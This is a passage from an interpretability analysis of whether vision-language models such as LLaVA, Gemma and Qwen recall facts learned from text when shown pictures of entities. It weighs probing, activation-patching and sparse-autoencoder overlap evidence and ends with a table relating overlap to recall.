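The evidence about timing is less clear. Venhoff and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify the object in a picture from each layer's activations at the question tokens, not the image tokens. In the LLaVA models, accuracy was poor until the middle to late layers, while in Gemma and Qwen it was high throughout. The late rise in LLaVA could mean that the model recognises the object late, or that it recognises the object early but the information reaches the question tokens late.

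Cohen and colleagues have evidence for the second possibility. They copied the image tokens' activations from an early layer into every later layer up to about layer 20, so that the language model couldn't process them further in those layers. A LLaVA-type model with the SigLIP vision encoder could still recognise nearly half of the entities even when they copied the activations from the input. Much of the recognition had evidently happened before the language model began processing the tokens.

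If late recognition caused the failures, entities that a model can recognise early should have a smaller accuracy gap between names and pictures. Their gap was slightly larger, at 18.2 points against 15.4 with CLIP and 18.3 against 17.0 with SigLIP. Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model doesn't benefit from recognising an entity early. As a proportion, though, the gap with SigLIP was smaller for the early group, whose accuracy from pictures was 56 percent of its accuracy from names, against 50 percent for the late group. Early recognition may help a little, but clearly not enough to close the gap.

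Venhoff and colleagues also argue that LLaVA's image tokens are misaligned with words at the input, because the average absolute cosine between randomly paired image tokens and words was only 0.06 to 0.08. But most words have nothing to do with any given patch, so this average would be low even if every patch closely matched one right word. LatentLens, which looks for the nearest words instead, found more of LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens to be interpretable than the other lenses did, yet this model is among those with the largest loss of recall.

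A model can evidently fail to recall a fact even when its image tokens resemble words, and it may be able to recall a fact despite low overlap in some layers. The evidence for the second possibility is only a hint, because it comes from two models of different sizes. Gemma 3 4B scored poorly on alignment in its middle layers, while the larger Gemma 3 12B recalled facts equally well from pictures and names.

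### After the model has named the entity

Written reasoning gives a model a second chance at the lookup, because once it has written "Bell Rock", the name passes through every layer as ordinary text. This fits the results for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which closed more than half of its gap when it could reason in writing. Reasoning has other benefits too, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B had almost no gap to close and still gained 15 points with pictures. LLaVA-1.5-7B gained nothing, partly because its answers became less structured.

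In newer models that reason at length before answering, recognition seems to be the main difficulty. Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, tested four such models on 1,257 questions about entities in pictures. On average, 76.3 percent of the wrong answers came from misidentifying the entity, and the models answered 84.9 percent of these questions correctly when given the name instead of the picture. So in about 65 percent of all errors (0.763 × 0.849), the model had learned the fact and could retrieve it from the entity's name, but misidentified the entity in the picture.

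Min and colleagues also inserted sentences into the model's reasoning just before its first wrong guess. A general description of the picture raised accuracy by only 2.1 points, while a distinctive clue raised it by 13.3 points. In a painting of two bearded men, such a clue would be the keys beside one of them, a traditional attribute of Saint Peter. The researchers had kept only clues that let another model name the entity without the picture, so this result shows that words can retrieve an entity, but not that the image tokens did.

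When a model names Bell Rock and then its builder, the photograph has still caused the retrieval, because it led to the name. But the features that the image tokens share with text may have played no part in getting from the name to the builder. One could test this by replacing the photograph with a plain grey image right after the model writes the name. If the model still names Stevenson, the written name was enough. An answer that gives the builder without first naming the lighthouse is better evidence about the image itself.

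### From weak overlap to no retrieval

The opposite argument starts from a low overlap score:

1. The photograph and the text have few active latents in common.
2. If the model used common features for them, the SAE would have found common latents.
3. The researchers examined the right layer and the right positions.
4. The photograph therefore retrieves nothing that the model learned from text.

The second premise is often false because the dictionary may be split into image latents and text latents, even when a concept's image and text directions are similar. A text-only SAE avoids this problem, but it may have no latent for Bell Rock.

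The third premise fails when the relevant information has moved. Cohen and colleagues tracked this by running LLaVA-1.5-7B on two pictures and copying the image tokens from one run into the other at a chosen layer. Suppose the model is identifying LeBron James and its image tokens are replaced with those for the Spotify logo. When the swap happened at layer 14 or earlier, the model always named the new entity. Its answers shifted abruptly at around layer 20, and from layer 25 on, it reliably named the original one. By then the information had moved from the image tokens to the question's token positions. The shift came at layer 17 in one related model and at layer 24 in another.

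An SAE applied to the image tokens at layer 28 of LLaVA-1.5-7B would therefore be applied to tokens that no longer affect the answer. Similarly, removing the image tokens after layer 12 in LLaVA-NeXT left descriptions almost as coherent as before. A low overlap score at the image tokens in layer 28 would not be evidence against retrieval, nor would a low score at the question's tokens in layer 5, before the image information has reached them.

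Researchers could cover both places by comparing the image tokens before the change and the question's positions after it. The second comparison would need a control, such as the same question with an unrelated picture, because the question's words activate latents of their own. Any Bell Rock latents that appeared only with the right photograph would then have come from the image.

Even if all three premises were true, they would show only that the image doesn't activate the features that the text activates at the layers and positions tested. The conclusion still wouldn't follow, because LLaVA's correct answers don't depend on the early lookup, which shows that a picture can lead to a stored fact by a different path from a name.

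### Overlap and recall together

None of these studies measured SAE overlap and factual recall on the same pictures, so each combination draws on separate results. In the table, recall means answering a question about a pictured entity without first writing its name. The questions cover only entities that the model can identify in the picture and facts that it knows when given the name.

| | Recall from the picture succeeds | Recall from the picture fails |
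|---|---|---|
| **Strong overlap** | The picture retrieves the fact, possibly through the same features as the name. Removing those features should make recall fail for both. Only a frozen or text-only starting model can show that the content came from text. | The picture may retrieve the concept, if interventions confirm shared use, but it doesn't retrieve the fact. The model may recognise the entity too late, pass the information on too late, or fail at the second step. |
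| **Weak overlap** | The picture retrieves the fact, so the low score can't mean that nothing was retrieved. The model may use a different path, or the SAE may have split the concept, or the researchers may have examined the wrong layer or position. | The picture doesn't retrieve the fact in a usable form. It may still retrieve the concept, since the model can name the entity. A split dictionary could explain the low overlap, and a failed second step could explain the missing fact. |
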